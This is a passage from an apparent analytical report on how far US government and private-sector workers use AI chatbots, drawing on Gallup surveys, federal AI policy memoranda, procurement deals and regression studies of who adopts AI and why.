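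The article may disagree with Makridis's own paper. If at least 25% of state and local employees used AI occasionally, the average across the public sector could be 22% only if almost no federal employees used it occasionally. The mismatch may instead be because he described his chart loosely, or because occasional use among state and local employees dipped that quarter, as it did nationally.

Missing answers could explain much of this. Makridis says details such as industry and occupation are missing for many respondents, but he doesn't say how many lack a sector. Suppose the sector was missing for 20 of every 100 workers, all in private companies. The other 80 would be 55 private-sector workers with total use of 41%, 15 government workers with 43%, and 10 nonprofit workers with, say, 50%. For the overall figure to reach 46%, total use among the missing 20 would have to be 60%, which is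 possible if they mostly had desk jobs. True private-sector use would then be 46%, three points above government's. This example is invented, and the missing workers could just as well include many government employees. But government's two-point lead is small enough for missing answers to reverse it.

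## Why did AI use rise in government?

Chatbots' low price and ease of use explain most of the rise better than the change in federal rules does. Makridis offers both explanations. He argues that employees can try generative AI without waiting for their IT department because it costs little and takes little training. He also argues that many federal agencies used to treat AI mainly as a risk to manage, sometimes at the expense of adoption. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies operate, told agencies in memorandum M-25-21 to speed up adoption.

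| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–25 May 2023 | Gallup finds 17% of public-sector employees using AI |
| 28 March 2024 | OMB issues M-24-10, the predecessor of M-25-21 |
| 11–25 May 2024 | Gallup finds 28% |
| 3 April 2025 | OMB issues M-25-21 |
| August 2025 | Federal agencies can get ChatGPT or Claude for $1 |
| 30 October–13 November 2025 | Gallup finds 43% |
| 9 December 2025 | The Defense Department opens its chatbot platform, GenAI.mil |
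| 29 December 2025 | Agencies' policies on generative AI fall due |

Public-sector use rose 11 points in the year to May 2024, long before the M-25-21 memorandum. It rose another 15 points over the next eighteen months, or 10 points a year. The share of government employees not counted as users shrank by about 13% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second, so the pace hardly changed. Gallup has published no public-sector total for May 2025, so it is unclear how many of the 15 points came after the memorandum.

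OMB's memoranda also bind only federal agencies, which employ about one government worker in eight. Even if federal use had risen from 28% in May 2024, the same rate as in the rest of government, to 100% by late 2025, that would have added only 9 points to the public-sector total (72 divided by 8). State and local employees, whom the memoranda do not cover, would still have accounted for the other 6 points of the 15-point rise. A more realistic federal rise of 30 points would have added less than 4.

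State and local employees also offer a rough comparison group. Frequent use rose by about the same amount among them as among federal employees between May 2025 and February 2026. If M-25-21 had greatly increased use, the rise should have been larger among federal employees. The federal sample is too small to rule out an effect of several points, but the figures don't suggest one.

### What the memorandum changed

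M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), replaced M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). M-24-10 was less restrictive than Makridis's account might suggest. OMB had already used it to tell agencies to increase their capacity to adopt AI, including generative AI, and to give major agencies a year to publish strategies for removing barriers. A Brookings article described the 2025 guidance as a sign of continuity.

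The stricter rules in both memoranda apply to AI that affects people's rights or safety. In 2024 OMB had separate categories for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. In 2025 it merged them into "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects. Examples include decisions about someone's access to housing, credit, a job or a government service. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compared the two sets of requirements for the Federation of American Scientists:

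| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use, impact assessment, staff training, human oversight | Required | Required |
| Independent review | By the chief AI officer or an advisory board | By anyone in the agency who did not help develop the system |
| Monitoring | Continuous | Periodic, with the frequency left to the agency |
| Plain-language public notice | Required | Dropped in favor of inviting feedback |
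| Rights of people affected | Notice, human consideration, remedies and a way to opt out | Human review and appeal |
| Small pilot projects | No special exemption | Exempt if the chief AI officer approves |

An agency must still stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the requirements, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer can grant one if compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably hinder critical operations. Enforcement looks weaker than the written rules. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the required risk-management information, though agencies had until April 2026 to document their compliance, which may explain some of the gaps. The earlier rules may not have held agencies back much either. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under the main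 federal AI policies of the time.

The rules on high-impact AI hardly matter for Gallup's measure. A federal analyst who asks a chatbot to shorten a report four times a year counts towards total use, and neither memorandum's stricter rules prevented that. Whether the agency permits chatbots at all matters more to that analyst. In M-25-21, OMB gave agencies 270 days to write a policy on acceptable use of generative AI, a deadline that fell six weeks after Gallup's late-2025 survey closed. The major agencies also had to publish AI strategies within 180 days, by the end of September. Langevin reports that most agencies' plans appeared in September and October, so they had little time to affect what employees told Gallup in early November.

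The memorandum may have worked faster as a signal that experimenting with AI was acceptable. Brookings interviewed federal technologists, several of whom had expanded successful pilot projects, and found that White House directives under both President Biden and President Trump often gave them official backing to experiment. But these were specialists running projects, and an ordinary employee deciding whether to use a chatbot may never have heard of M-25-21.

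When the White House (2025) released the memorandum, it quoted Greg Barbaccia, of the federal chief information officer's office, who blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for a widening gap in AI adoption. Gallup's figures show federal employees falling behind private-sector ones in frequent use after 2023. But by May 2025, state and local employees, who aren't subject to OMB's rules, were about as far behind. State and local governments have their own bureaucracies, so Barbaccia may be right about the general cause even if the federal guidance was a small part of it.

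### Which chatbots federal employees received

Official chatbots reached most federal employees too late to explain the early growth. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government, made its first large offer on 6 August 2025, when it announced that any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, for $1 for a year (GSA, 2025). Maginative's *OpenAI Is Offering ChatGPT Enterprise to the Entire Federal Government for $1* puts the usual price at around $60 per user per month. On 12 August, GSA (2025) announced a similar $1 offer for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

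These offers were to agencies, which had to sign up and satisfy security rules before their staff could use anything. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025), published that December, called security authorization one of the biggest hurdles to federal AI adoption. GSA expected to complete its first three fast-track authorizations for AI products in January 2026. The price had therefore fallen to almost nothing months before the fast track authorized any products.

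Agencies could also use USAi, a free platform that GSA launched in August 2025 so that they could try chatbots from several companies in a secure setting. By June 2026 more than 25 agencies had joined. MeriTalk reported that GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year, while FEDmanager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use* gave the number as 16. Both were reporting the same official's remarks at the same conference, so one of them probably misheard. The official also said that 70% of GSA's own staff now used AI regularly, up from 15% at the start of the Trump administration. Other agencies are unlikely to match that increase, because GSA runs the program and promotes it to them.

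The largest rollout came in the Defense Department, which the administration calls the War Department. On 9 December 2025 the War Department (2025) opened GenAI.mil with a version of Google's Gemini, for military personnel, civilians and contractors alike. Officials have published a series of user numbers since then:

| When reported | Users | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | More than 1 million | Different people since the launch |
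| Mid-June 2026 | 1.5 million | Personnel using the platform |
| Late June 2026 | More than 1.6 million | Users, with no period given |
| Start of September 2026 | 1.7 million | Users, with no period given |
| Late September 2026 | More than 2 million | Users in one week |

The first figure comes from the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and the next three come from DefenseScoop (2026), the department's AI office (CDAO, 2026) and Fortune (2026). The first million would include anyone who logged in once and never returned. The weekly figure, from Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026), is stronger evidence of continuing use. It equals two thirds of the department's 3 million personnel, though the true share is lower if the weekly count includes contractors and the 3 million does not.

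DefenseScoop also reports that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, gave a starting point of 80,000 AI users in December 2025. That would be under 3% of the workforce, when Gallup was finding frequent use in the mid-teens or higher among federal employees. Michael was probably counting the users of particular official tools. If so, some of the apparent growth since then would be people who already used AI and switched to a platform where the department could count them. Defense staff also had an earlier chatbot, NIPRGPT, which was open to everyone in the department by default, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *USAi Platform Breaks Down Barriers to AI for Federal Workforce*.

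GenAI.mil cannot have contributed to Gallup's 43%, because it opened almost four weeks after the survey closed, but it may have contributed to the higher federal figure in February 2026. Announcement dates are also a poor guide to when workers could use a tool. The department announced in February that ChatGPT would join the platform, but Fortune reported the arrival of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok only at the start of September.

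On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, after a dispute with the company over military uses of its AI. GSA removed Claude from USAi and from its purchasing schedule the same day, and Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that the $1 deal was over. The Treasury also moved to drop Claude, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026). A federal court paused the order on 26 March, and GSA then restored Claude. We can infer little about the trend from this withdrawal, because Gallup's sector figures end around the time it happened and employees who lost Claude could often use another chatbot.

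The $1 offers were temporary. Under an agreement that GSA expected to take effect on 1 October 2026, agencies pay for ChatGPT according to how much they use it, at half the normal rate. GSA says its AI deals have expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, but many of them may not use the chatbots.

If official tools came late, early users in government presumably relied on public chatbots or on AI built into software they already had. This inference fits the growth in use, which came more from occasional than from frequent use. It also fits hiring patterns. Makridis notes that fewer than 0.3% of public-sector job advertisements were for AI-related work, so specialists cannot have produced the increase.

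Better models, habit and word of mouth among colleagues probably also caused much of the rise. Price alone does not fully explain it, since ChatGPT has had a free version since late 2022 and use kept rising for years afterwards. These other causes would have affected government and business alike, which fits the equal rise in total use in the two sectors.

### Counts of federal AI projects

Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI "use cases", meaning particular applications of AI such as a system that sorts benefit claims. Brookings compared three years of them:

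| Year | Use cases | Agencies reporting | Share from large agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 21 | – |
| 2024 | about 2,130 | – | 69% |
| 2025 | more than 3,600 | 41 | 76% |

The 13 large agencies (those with more than 15,000 employees) reported an average of 211 AI use cases each in 2025, compared with 48 for midsize agencies and five for small ones. Five large agencies accounted for over half of the total every year. Brookings' percentages for individual departments imply about 445 use cases at Health and Human Services, 370 at Veterans Affairs and 315 at Justice.

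Some of this concentration reflects agency size. Veterans Affairs has more than 400,000 employees and reported fewer than one use case per 1,000 employees. Midsize agencies all have fewer than 15,000 employees, and the average one reported more than three per 1,000. Large agencies report most of the use cases, but their staff do not necessarily use AI more.

The number of reported AI use cases grew fivefold in two years. Some of that growth is real, but Brookings attributes part of it to OMB's clearer instructions on what to report. Agencies still apply the instructions differently. Some listed statistical software such as R as an AI use case, and some listed one tool several times because several offices used it. Nearly 60% of the use cases with a known status were pilots or not yet operating.

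Federal AI inventories count projects, not the people who use them. A chatbot for a whole department can be one entry, and so can a program that three analysts run once a month. The Defense Department does not have to file an inventory, so GenAI.mil, with 2 million users in a week, is not in the total. In its account of how it built USAi, GSA writes that agencies "more than doubled their use" of AI between 2023 and 2025, but it cites a January 2025 government report that most likely counted projects rather than users.

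The inventories are more useful for showing what holds official projects back. Brookings identifies a shortage of specialists, a cautious culture, slow procurement and low public trust. It also points to a budget process that starts a year and a half before the money becomes available, which is slow given how quickly AI changes. It cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that OMB's guidance does not fully address the privacy risks of agencies' AI use. These obstacles matter much more to an agency building a system to screen medical claims than to someone using a chatbot to draft an email.

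Surveys that AI vendors commission are even weaker evidence. The headline of Kelly (2026), *New Google Public Sector research*, announced that nearly 90% of federal agencies were already using AI, but the text below it says that nearly 90% of respondents working for agencies were "planning to or are already using AI". The survey covered 250 IT leaders and "influencers", several of whom may have worked for the same agency. People in such jobs know more about AI and use it more than most of their colleagues. Google also sells Gemini to the government, and after reporting that 75% of respondents cited budget constraints, Kelly reminds readers of Google's discount. The finding that 48% named security as a barrier is more believable, because GSA describes the same problem from its own experience.

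### State and local governments

State and local governments employ more people than the federal government, but there is less evidence about which AI tools their workers have. Maginative mentions ChatGPT pilot programs in Pennsylvania and North Carolina. FedScoop reported in August 2025 that state and local governments could also buy ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through GSA's purchasing schedule, and GSA's new agreement with OpenAI covers them too. But access to a purchasing schedule is even weaker evidence of use than a federal license, because each state, county or school district must still decide to buy the tools.

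The timing again suggests that employees found the tools for themselves, because the Hoover Institution's survey found one in four state and local workers already using generative AI by October 2024, ten months before the discounts. More direct evidence has to come from asking employees. The MissionSquare Research Institute surveyed public workers about their use of AI and attitudes towards it, and *AI adoption in state and local government* (Liu, 2026) uses that survey to examine what makes adoption succeed and what gives employees confidence in it.

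### Did the 2025 job cuts change who answered?

The federal government cut its workforce in 2025, so Gallup's federal respondents in early 2026 came from a somewhat different group than those in 2024. If the people who left mostly didn't use AI, the rate of AI use would rise even if nobody who stayed changed their habits.

This effect can only have been small. Suppose 15% of federal employees used AI frequently, and one in ten employees then left, none of them frequent users. The rate among those remaining would be 16.7% (15 divided by 90). Departures alone could have raised the rate to 25%, about what Gallup found in early 2026, only if 40% of the workforce had left, none of them frequent users, and the cuts were far smaller than that. The effect on the whole public sector would be even smaller. If total federal use was 28% and one in ten employees left, all of them non-users, the federal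 rate would rise by about 3 points and the public-sector rate by about 0.4.

The cuts may even have lowered the rate of AI use. Brookings points out that the government had hired many of its AI specialists less than a year earlier, and that new employees on probation are easier to dismiss. Departures of older employees would have raised the rate, since frequent use declines with age.

The cuts may also have led some of the remaining employees to use AI to cope with the work their colleagues left behind. Others may have avoided AI, or been slow to admit using it, because the administration had openly linked it to reducing staff. Brookings suggests this link may have made agencies more hesitant to adopt AI.

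## Which workers use AI, and which do not?

AI use depends mostly on the kind of work people do. Gallup reports that 44% of technology employees used AI every day in August 2026, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and 8% to 17% in seven other industries. The share among all employees was 16%. Use also rises with rank, income and education, partly because senior, well-paid and highly educated people are more likely to do desk work.

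### Industries and occupations

Total use ranged from 77% in technology to 33% in retail in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Kemp.

| Industry | Total use, Q4 2025 | Daily use, Q4 2025 | Daily use, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 77% | 31% | 44% |
| Finance | 64% | – | 29% |
| Colleges and universities | 63% | – | 8–17% |
| Professional services | 62% | 16% | 24% |
| Primary and secondary education | 56% | – | 8–17% |
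| Healthcare, manufacturing, government, community services | about 41–43% | – | 8–17% |
| Retail | 33% | 10% | 8–17% |
| All employees | 46% | 12% | 16% |

The last column is correct only if Gallup used the same ten industries in both rounds. If it did, AI use was about as common in colleges as in finance in late 2025, but daily use was far less common in colleges by August. Daily use in technology rose 13 points in those nine months, compared with four points among all employees.

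Retail comes last partly because Gallup's ten industries don't include hotels and restaurants. Makridis uses a different list, and in early 2026 he found frequent AI use near 15% in hospitality, travel and food, compared with about 20% in retail and 60% in technology. Frequent use in hospitality had barely grown since mid-2025. He shows only industries with at least 300 respondents, so the margin of error on the 15% could be as large as 6 points, which is still far smaller than the gap with technology.

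His results by occupation follow a similar order. About 57% of people in computer and mathematical jobs used AI frequently, and 44% in business and finance jobs. The share was below 15% in personal care and transport. Surprisingly, the share among office and administrative staff was in the low 20s in percent, below the average for all workers, although they work at desks and handle text all day.

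### Jobs that people could do from home

In remote-capable jobs, total use rose from 28% in the second quarter of 2023 to 66% in late 2025. In other jobs it rose from 15% to 32%. Both rates slightly more than doubled, but the gap between them grew from 13 points to 34.

These rates imply that about 41% of employees had remote-capable jobs, since total use averaged 46% across all employees. Kemp's figures for frequent and daily use give almost the same share. Of every 100 employees, then, about 40 were non-users in jobs that people can't do from home (68% of 59), and 14 were non-users in remote-capable jobs (34% of 41). Roughly three quarters of non-users therefore had jobs that they couldn't do from home.

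Some workers in such jobs do use AI. *Meet a 70-year-old Home Depot store associate who uses AI* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) describes Gene Walinski, who works in the electrical department of a Florida hardware store. About once an hour, he uses his own phone to ask an AI assistant about products he doesn't know well. His employer didn't ask him to do this and hasn't tried to stop him.

The split between remote-capable and other jobs can't explain all the variation in AI use. If every technology employee had a remote-capable job and used AI at the average rate for such jobs, total use in the industry would be 66%, not 77%. Some kinds of desk work suit AI much better than others, and programming suits it especially well.

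### Rank and income

Leaders use AI more than anyone they manage. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* gives these shares for frequent use:

| Rank | Q2 2023 | Q2 2026 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 17% | 51% | 34 |
| Managers | 15% | 36% | 21 |
| Individual contributors | 9% | 26% | 17 |

In 2023, managers were almost as likely as leaders to use AI frequently. Their rate is now much closer to that of individual contributors, the employees who are responsible only for their own work. Leaders were about twice as likely as individual contributors to use AI frequently in 2023 and still are, but the gap has grown from 8 to 25 percentage points.

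Kemp attributes part of the difference to leaders' more frequent office work. This can't explain all of it, because total use among leaders in late 2025 was 69%, above the 66% average for remote-capable jobs, even though some leaders run factories or restaurants. If 80% of leaders had remote-capable jobs, the averages for remote-capable and other jobs would predict total use of 59% among leaders, ten points below the actual figure.

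Better access to AI doesn't explain the rest of the gap either. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports that among employees whose organizations make AI available, 67% of leaders, 52% of managers, 50% of project managers and 46% of individual contributors use it frequently. The 21-point gap between leaders and individual contributors is the same as in the whole workforce a quarter earlier (44% against 23%).

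Household income shows a similar pattern, but most of the difference is at the top. Makridis found that in early 2026, nearly 46% of workers in households with $180,000 or more a year used AI frequently, compared with about 33% at $120,000 to $179,900 and 26% at $90,000 to $119,900. The share was about 20% at $48,000 to $89,900 and about 19% below $48,000. In 2023, frequent use was between 8% and 11% in most brackets. Occasional use varied much less with income throughout the period.

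These brackets are based on household income, not individual wages. Two nurses who live together and each earn $90,000 are in the top bracket, and so is a part-time shop assistant married to a surgeon. The gap in AI use between well-paid and badly paid jobs is therefore probably wider than the gap between household brackets.

### Education, age and sex

Comparing graduates with other workers mixes the effect of education with everything else that differs between them, such as age and hours. Makridis separates these with a regression, which estimates the difference linked to each characteristic while holding the others constant:

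frequent use = a + b₁ × (college degree) + b₂ × (age) + b₃ × (male) + … + error

The left-hand side is 1 for frequent users and 0 for everyone else. A b₁ of 0.144 means that graduates are 14.4 percentage points more likely to be frequent users than people who never went to college but match them in age, sex and the other listed respects. He ran eight versions with different sets of workplace questions. The middle column here comes from the version with the most answers, 71,116.

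| Comparison | Difference in frequent use (points) | Range over the eight versions |
|---|---|---|
| College degree or more, against no college | +14.4 | 9.0 to 15.6 |
| Some college, against no college | +3.1 | 0.9 to 3.9 |
| Full time, against part time | +7.5 | 5.2 to 8.0 |
| Men, against women | +2.7 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| Ten years older | about −2 | about −1 to −3 |
| White, against neither white nor Black | −4.2 | −3.1 to −4.2 |

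Education matters far more than age or sex. A 60-year-old is about 6 percentage points less likely to be a frequent user than an otherwise similar 30-year-old, which is less than half the difference a degree makes. The difference between men and women is small, and in the analysis with the most controls it is within the margin of error. But that analysis has fewer than 20,000 answers and doesn't rule out a gap of nearly 3 points.

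Unadjusted gaps can be larger. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports how often people who use AI at work had done so in the past week. Among men, 29% had not used it and 41% had used it on some days, leaving about 30% who used it daily. Among women, 32% had not used it and 50% had used it on some days, leaving about 18% who used it daily. Men and women often do different jobs, which probably explains some of this difference in daily use. Daily use was 26% among users under 50 and 20% among older users.

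Makridis's regressions control for whether people actually work remotely, a rough stand-in for desk work, but not for their occupation or industry, so they can't show how much of the education gap comes from jobs. A graduate accountant and a roofer who left school at 18 still count as comparable if neither works from home. Much of the 14-point education gap could reflect the jobs that degrees lead to. The differences by age and sex could also shrink or grow in a comparison within occupations.

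### Differences between people in the same job

A separate survey comes closer to comparing workers in the same job. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked US workers for their detailed occupation, then showed each one the ten most important tasks for that occupation in a federal database. Respondents marked the tasks they regularly did and those they used generative AI for.

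"Exposure scores" use the tasks in each occupation to predict how suitable it is for AI. Depending on the score, they explained between 5% and 53% of the variation across occupations in the AI use that workers reported. Even the best score left almost half of the variation unexplained, so the tasks in a job are only part of the reason its workers use AI.

Clerical workers used AI less than the scores predicted, as in Makridis's results. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have modest technical skills and face privacy or compliance rules. In occupations where AI use was higher than predicted, people tended to have a lot of freedom in how they work. This freedom could also explain why leaders use AI more than expected from their office jobs alone, since they need less permission to try something and have more varied work to try it on.

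Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a summary of the research, lists some occupations whose workers use AI at roughly double the predicted rate, including special education teachers (70.9%), computer and office machine repairers (75.7%) and laundry and dry-cleaning workers (49.0%). Rates for such narrow occupations probably come from few respondents, so the decimal places have little meaning.

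AI use still varied widely among people doing very similar work. In most occupations, fewer than half of workers used generative AI, and some people used it for more of their tasks than colleagues with the same tasks did. Occupation therefore indicates how likely a worker is to use AI but doesn't reliably predict whether any one person does. Much of the remaining variation must come from people's habits, attitudes and employers, including whether a manager supports AI use.

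### AI users more often hold good jobs

In October 2026, Gallup and its partners published results on AI from a survey of more than 17,000 US workers. Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) reports that 52% of employees who used AI at least weekly had "quality jobs", compared with 32% of those who never used it and 41% of all workers. The study rates jobs on pay and benefits, safety and respect, chances to grow, a say in decisions, and control over schedules and workload.

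Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, gives the size of the groups: 28% used AI at least weekly and 54% had not used it at work. The other 18% must have used it less than weekly. If Q is the share of that group in quality jobs,

0.28 × 52% + 0.54 × 32% + 0.18 × Q = 41%

which gives Q = 51%. Rounding could move the result by several points either way, but light users seem about as likely as weekly users to have good jobs. If AI itself made jobs better, weekly users should be clearly ahead of people who rarely touch it. The pattern fits better with good jobs leading people to AI, because such jobs more often involve desk work, training and some freedom to experiment.

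*AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) also describes AI users as more likely to "already hold quality jobs". The 52% and 32% compare different people at one time, so they can't establish whether AI use or the quality job came first. More than 11,000 people answered the survey in both 2025 and 2026, so researchers could test this by checking whether those who started using AI between the two rounds already had better jobs in 2025.

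The definition of a quality job also partly overlaps with AI use. It includes opportunities to build skills and a say in how the employer introduces technology, and an employer who offers AI training may improve an employee's answers on both.

### Why some employees don't use AI

In February 2026, Gallup asked employees whose organizations make AI available why they didn't use it, or used it only infrequently. Kemp reports four main reasons:

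| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% | 10 |
| Concerned about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% | 5 |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% | 18 |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% | 17 |

The shares of non-users citing each reason add up to 171%, so many people gave more than one. For example, Michael Bingham, a Florida pastor in O'Brien and Sanders's report, got "gibberish" from a chatbot about a medieval theologian, and he also objects in principle to a "soulless" machine helping with his sermons.

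Kemp concludes that doubts about usefulness and ethics are the biggest barriers to starting, because non-users and infrequent users differ most on these. Privacy worries are almost as common among users as among non-users, so they seem to limit use more than prevent it. But the difference in doubts about usefulness may partly be a result of using AI. Infrequent users have had a chance to find something it could do for them, which would lower the share who call it useless, whatever they believed beforehand.

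Habit was the most common of the four reasons non-users gave for not using AI, and having no use for it was the least common. About a month earlier, Kemp had written that lack of usefulness was the most common barrier in Gallup's research. The difference may come from who was asked, since employers who provide AI probably have more jobs that suit it. Habit and usefulness are also hard to separate, because someone who expects little benefit from AI has good reason to keep working as before.

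These answers leave out most of the country's non-users. Kemp reported that 41% of employees said their organization had integrated AI, and Gallup presumably asked only them. At least 46% of people at every rank in such organizations used AI frequently, so non-users there can't have been more than 22% of all employees (54% of 41%). About half of all employees didn't use AI at the time, so more than half of non-users worked for organizations that hadn't adopted AI or didn't know whether theirs had.

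SurveyMonkey (2026) found a different pattern in an August poll for CNBC. Between 21% and 26% of non-users cited each concern on the list, so none stood out. People who used AI once a month or less worried more, with 39% citing privacy or security and 37% citing ethics. If the poll included non-users without access to AI at work, such as roofers whose employers have never mentioned it, many of them may never have had to decide whether to use it. They may therefore have no particular reason for not using it, whereas an office worker who ignores a chatbot the company provides has probably thought of one.

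## Do managers and company plans make people use AI?

In Gallup's surveys, employees use AI much more often if they say their manager supports it. Gallup, which sells training for managers, calls manager support "the strongest driver of widespread adoption", but its surveys can't show that the support is the cause, because employees who report it may also differ from the others in their jobs, tools and attitudes.

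Makridis gives the comparison for organizations that have adopted AI:

| Sector | Manager support | Frequent use | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | High | 65% | 88% |
| Public | Low | 37% | 78% |
| Private | High | 80% | 94% |
| Private | Low | 44% | 76% |

Frequent AI use is more common among employees with high manager support than among those with low support, by 28 points in government and 36 points in the private sector. Makridis suggests that a lack of clear direction and manager support may help explain why government has historically lagged in AI adoption. But frequent use is lower in government than in the private sector by 7 points where support is low and 15 where it is high, so equal support would not close the gap between the sectors.

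Makridis doesn't define "high" and "low" support. Gallup's similar comparisons are between employees who strongly agree that their manager actively supports AI and everyone else, including those who agree less strongly. Gallup found that 36% of employees strongly agreed in 2026, and that 78% of them used AI frequently, compared with 44% of everyone else.

These figures imply that about 56% of employees in AI-adopting organizations use AI frequently (36% of 78% plus 64% of 44%). In May 2026, 47% of employees worked in such organizations and 30% of the whole workforce used AI frequently, which implies that about 7% of all other employees were frequent users. Unless more employers adopt AI, manager support could raise frequent use from 30% to at most about 40% of the workforce, and only if every manager in an AI-adopting organization became strongly supportive and the whole gap between 78% and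 44% were due to managers.

The true effect is probably smaller, because managers have more reason to encourage AI where it suits the work. A team that writes reports would use AI more than a team that repairs roofs, whatever their managers said. Kemp reports in *Manager Support Drives Employee AI Adoption* that 44% of non-users said their main reason was that AI couldn't help with their work, while 16% said they had no access to it. Gallup also finds that frequent use is strongly linked to how well AI fits into existing workflows, and supportive managers may be more common where the software works well.

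Some of Gallup's larger ratios may partly reflect how people answer surveys. Employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI were 2.1 times as likely to use it frequently, but 8.8 times as likely to strongly agree that it gave them more opportunities to do what they do best. Some people tend to choose "strongly agree" whatever the statement, which would inflate the second ratio much more than the first.

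### Which employees report a clear plan?

Makridis also writes that 37% of public-sector and 53% of private-sector employees said their organization had a clear AI strategy in late 2025. Smart Cities Dive took the 37% to cover all public-sector employees. But Tech.co reports that only 26% of all US employees said in November 2025 that their employer had a clear strategy. Government employs about 15% of workers and private companies about 75%, so if the sector figures covered everyone, the national figure would be at least

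0.15 × 37% + 0.75 × 53% = 45%

The sector figures most likely cover only employees of AI-adopting organizations, because Makridis discusses those organizations just before giving the figures. That quarter, 38% of employees worked at such organizations. If half of them reported a plan, they would account for 19 of the 26 points. About one in nine of the remaining employees would have to report a plan to account for the other 7 points, which is plausible, since an employer can announce a plan before it introduces any software.

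Different wording is a less likely explanation. The sector figures might include people who agree only mildly, since Gallup describes a similar 25% in mid-2026 as the share who "strongly agree" that there is a clear plan. But the question in Makridis's working paper allows only "yes" or "no", and about 23% of the job changers he studied answered yes, close to the national figure.

The share of all employees who report a clear plan rose from 15% in mid-2024 to 26% in November 2025, and was still 26% in August 2026. Over those nine months, frequent AI use rose from 26% to 32%. The rise in frequent use during 2026 therefore can't be due to more employees learning of a plan.

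### A model of the worker's choice

Makridis offers a theory of why plans and managers might matter. A worker chooses a, the share of tasks to do with AI, from 0 to 1. Each of these tasks brings a benefit B, which depends on how far the employer has built AI into the work (E) and how clearly managers explain its use (S). AI also has a cost c, because experimenting takes time and mistakes can look bad. The cost is lower when employees trust that a mistake won't hurt their careers (θ). The worker picks the a that maximizes

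a × B(E, S) − c(a; θ)

The worker keeps adding tasks until the cost of one more equals its benefit. In Makridis's worked example, the total cost is a²/(2θ) and the benefit of one more task is B = α + βE + γSE, where α, β and γ are constants. The best choice is then a = θ × B, up to a limit of 1.

Suppose α and β are 0.2, γ is 0.3 and E is 1. B is then 0.4 if managers explain nothing (S = 0) and 0.7 if they explain the plan fully (S = 1). If θ is 0.5, a full explanation raises the share of tasks done with AI from 20% to 35%. If θ is 1, it raises the share from 40% to 70%, so the explanation has a larger effect where employees trust their leaders. If the employer has built no AI into the work (E = 0), the explanation has no effect.

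The model can't test whether plans cause use, because Makridis assumes that managers act first and workers respond. In an extension of the model, employers who invest more in building AI into the work also find it worthwhile to explain it clearly, so employees who report a clear plan would also tend to have better tools. If a survey doesn't measure the tools, researchers would attribute the effect of both to the plan.

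### The 27-point difference

Two of the eight regressions that Makridis used for education and age also include whether the employee reports a clear plan. In the fuller one, employees who report a plan are about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently (0.268, with a standard error of 0.012). The 95% range is therefore 24 to 29 points, so chance is not a serious explanation. Each control has a purpose:

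| Control | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| Survey round | Plans and AI use both became more common over time |
| Education, age, full-time work | Graduates, younger people and full-time staff use AI more and also report plans more often |
| Remote work | A rough stand-in for desk work |
| Sex, race, marriage, children | Other personal differences linked to AI use |
| Feedback, respect, concern for well-being, connection to the culture, promises kept to customers | A clear plan may just be a sign of a well-run employer |
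| Trust in leadership | People who trust their leaders may experiment more and also judge the plan more kindly |

Controlling for the workplace practices and trust in leadership lowered the estimate only slightly, from 29 points to 27. The estimate stayed at 27 when Makridis also controlled for whether people expected AI to replace their job.

But he left out industry, occupation and whether the employer had adopted AI. The last omission could account for most or all of the 27 points. Gallup's figures for May 2026 imply that 56% of employees in AI-adopting organizations use AI frequently, compared with 7% elsewhere. Suppose that having a plan has no effect on use. If everyone who reports a plan works for an AI-adopting organization, 56% of them will be frequent users, compared with about 21% of other employees, a gap of about 35 points. If a quarter of those who report a plan work elsewhere,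 the gap is still about 18 points.

This problem doesn't affect the manager-support gaps of 28 and 36 points, because Makridis calculated them only for organizations that had adopted AI. But the gaps aren't adjusted for education, type of job or anything else.

Workers also report both their company's plan and their own AI use, and frequent users may be more likely to notice a plan. This alone could create a gap in AI use between those who report a plan and those who don't. For example, a company might send its plan to all 100 employees, 40 of whom already use AI frequently, without changing anyone's use. If 30 of those 40 remember the plan, but only 24 of the other 60 do, then 56% of those who report a plan are frequent users, compared with 22% of those who don't, a gap of 34 points.

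Makridis's results give some reason to expect this. Graduates were about 10 points more likely than people who never went to college to report a clear plan. Recent meaningful feedback was the workplace practice most closely linked to reporting one. He concludes that employees infer a strategy more from everyday conversations with managers than from formal announcements. Employees who already use AI probably have more of those conversations.

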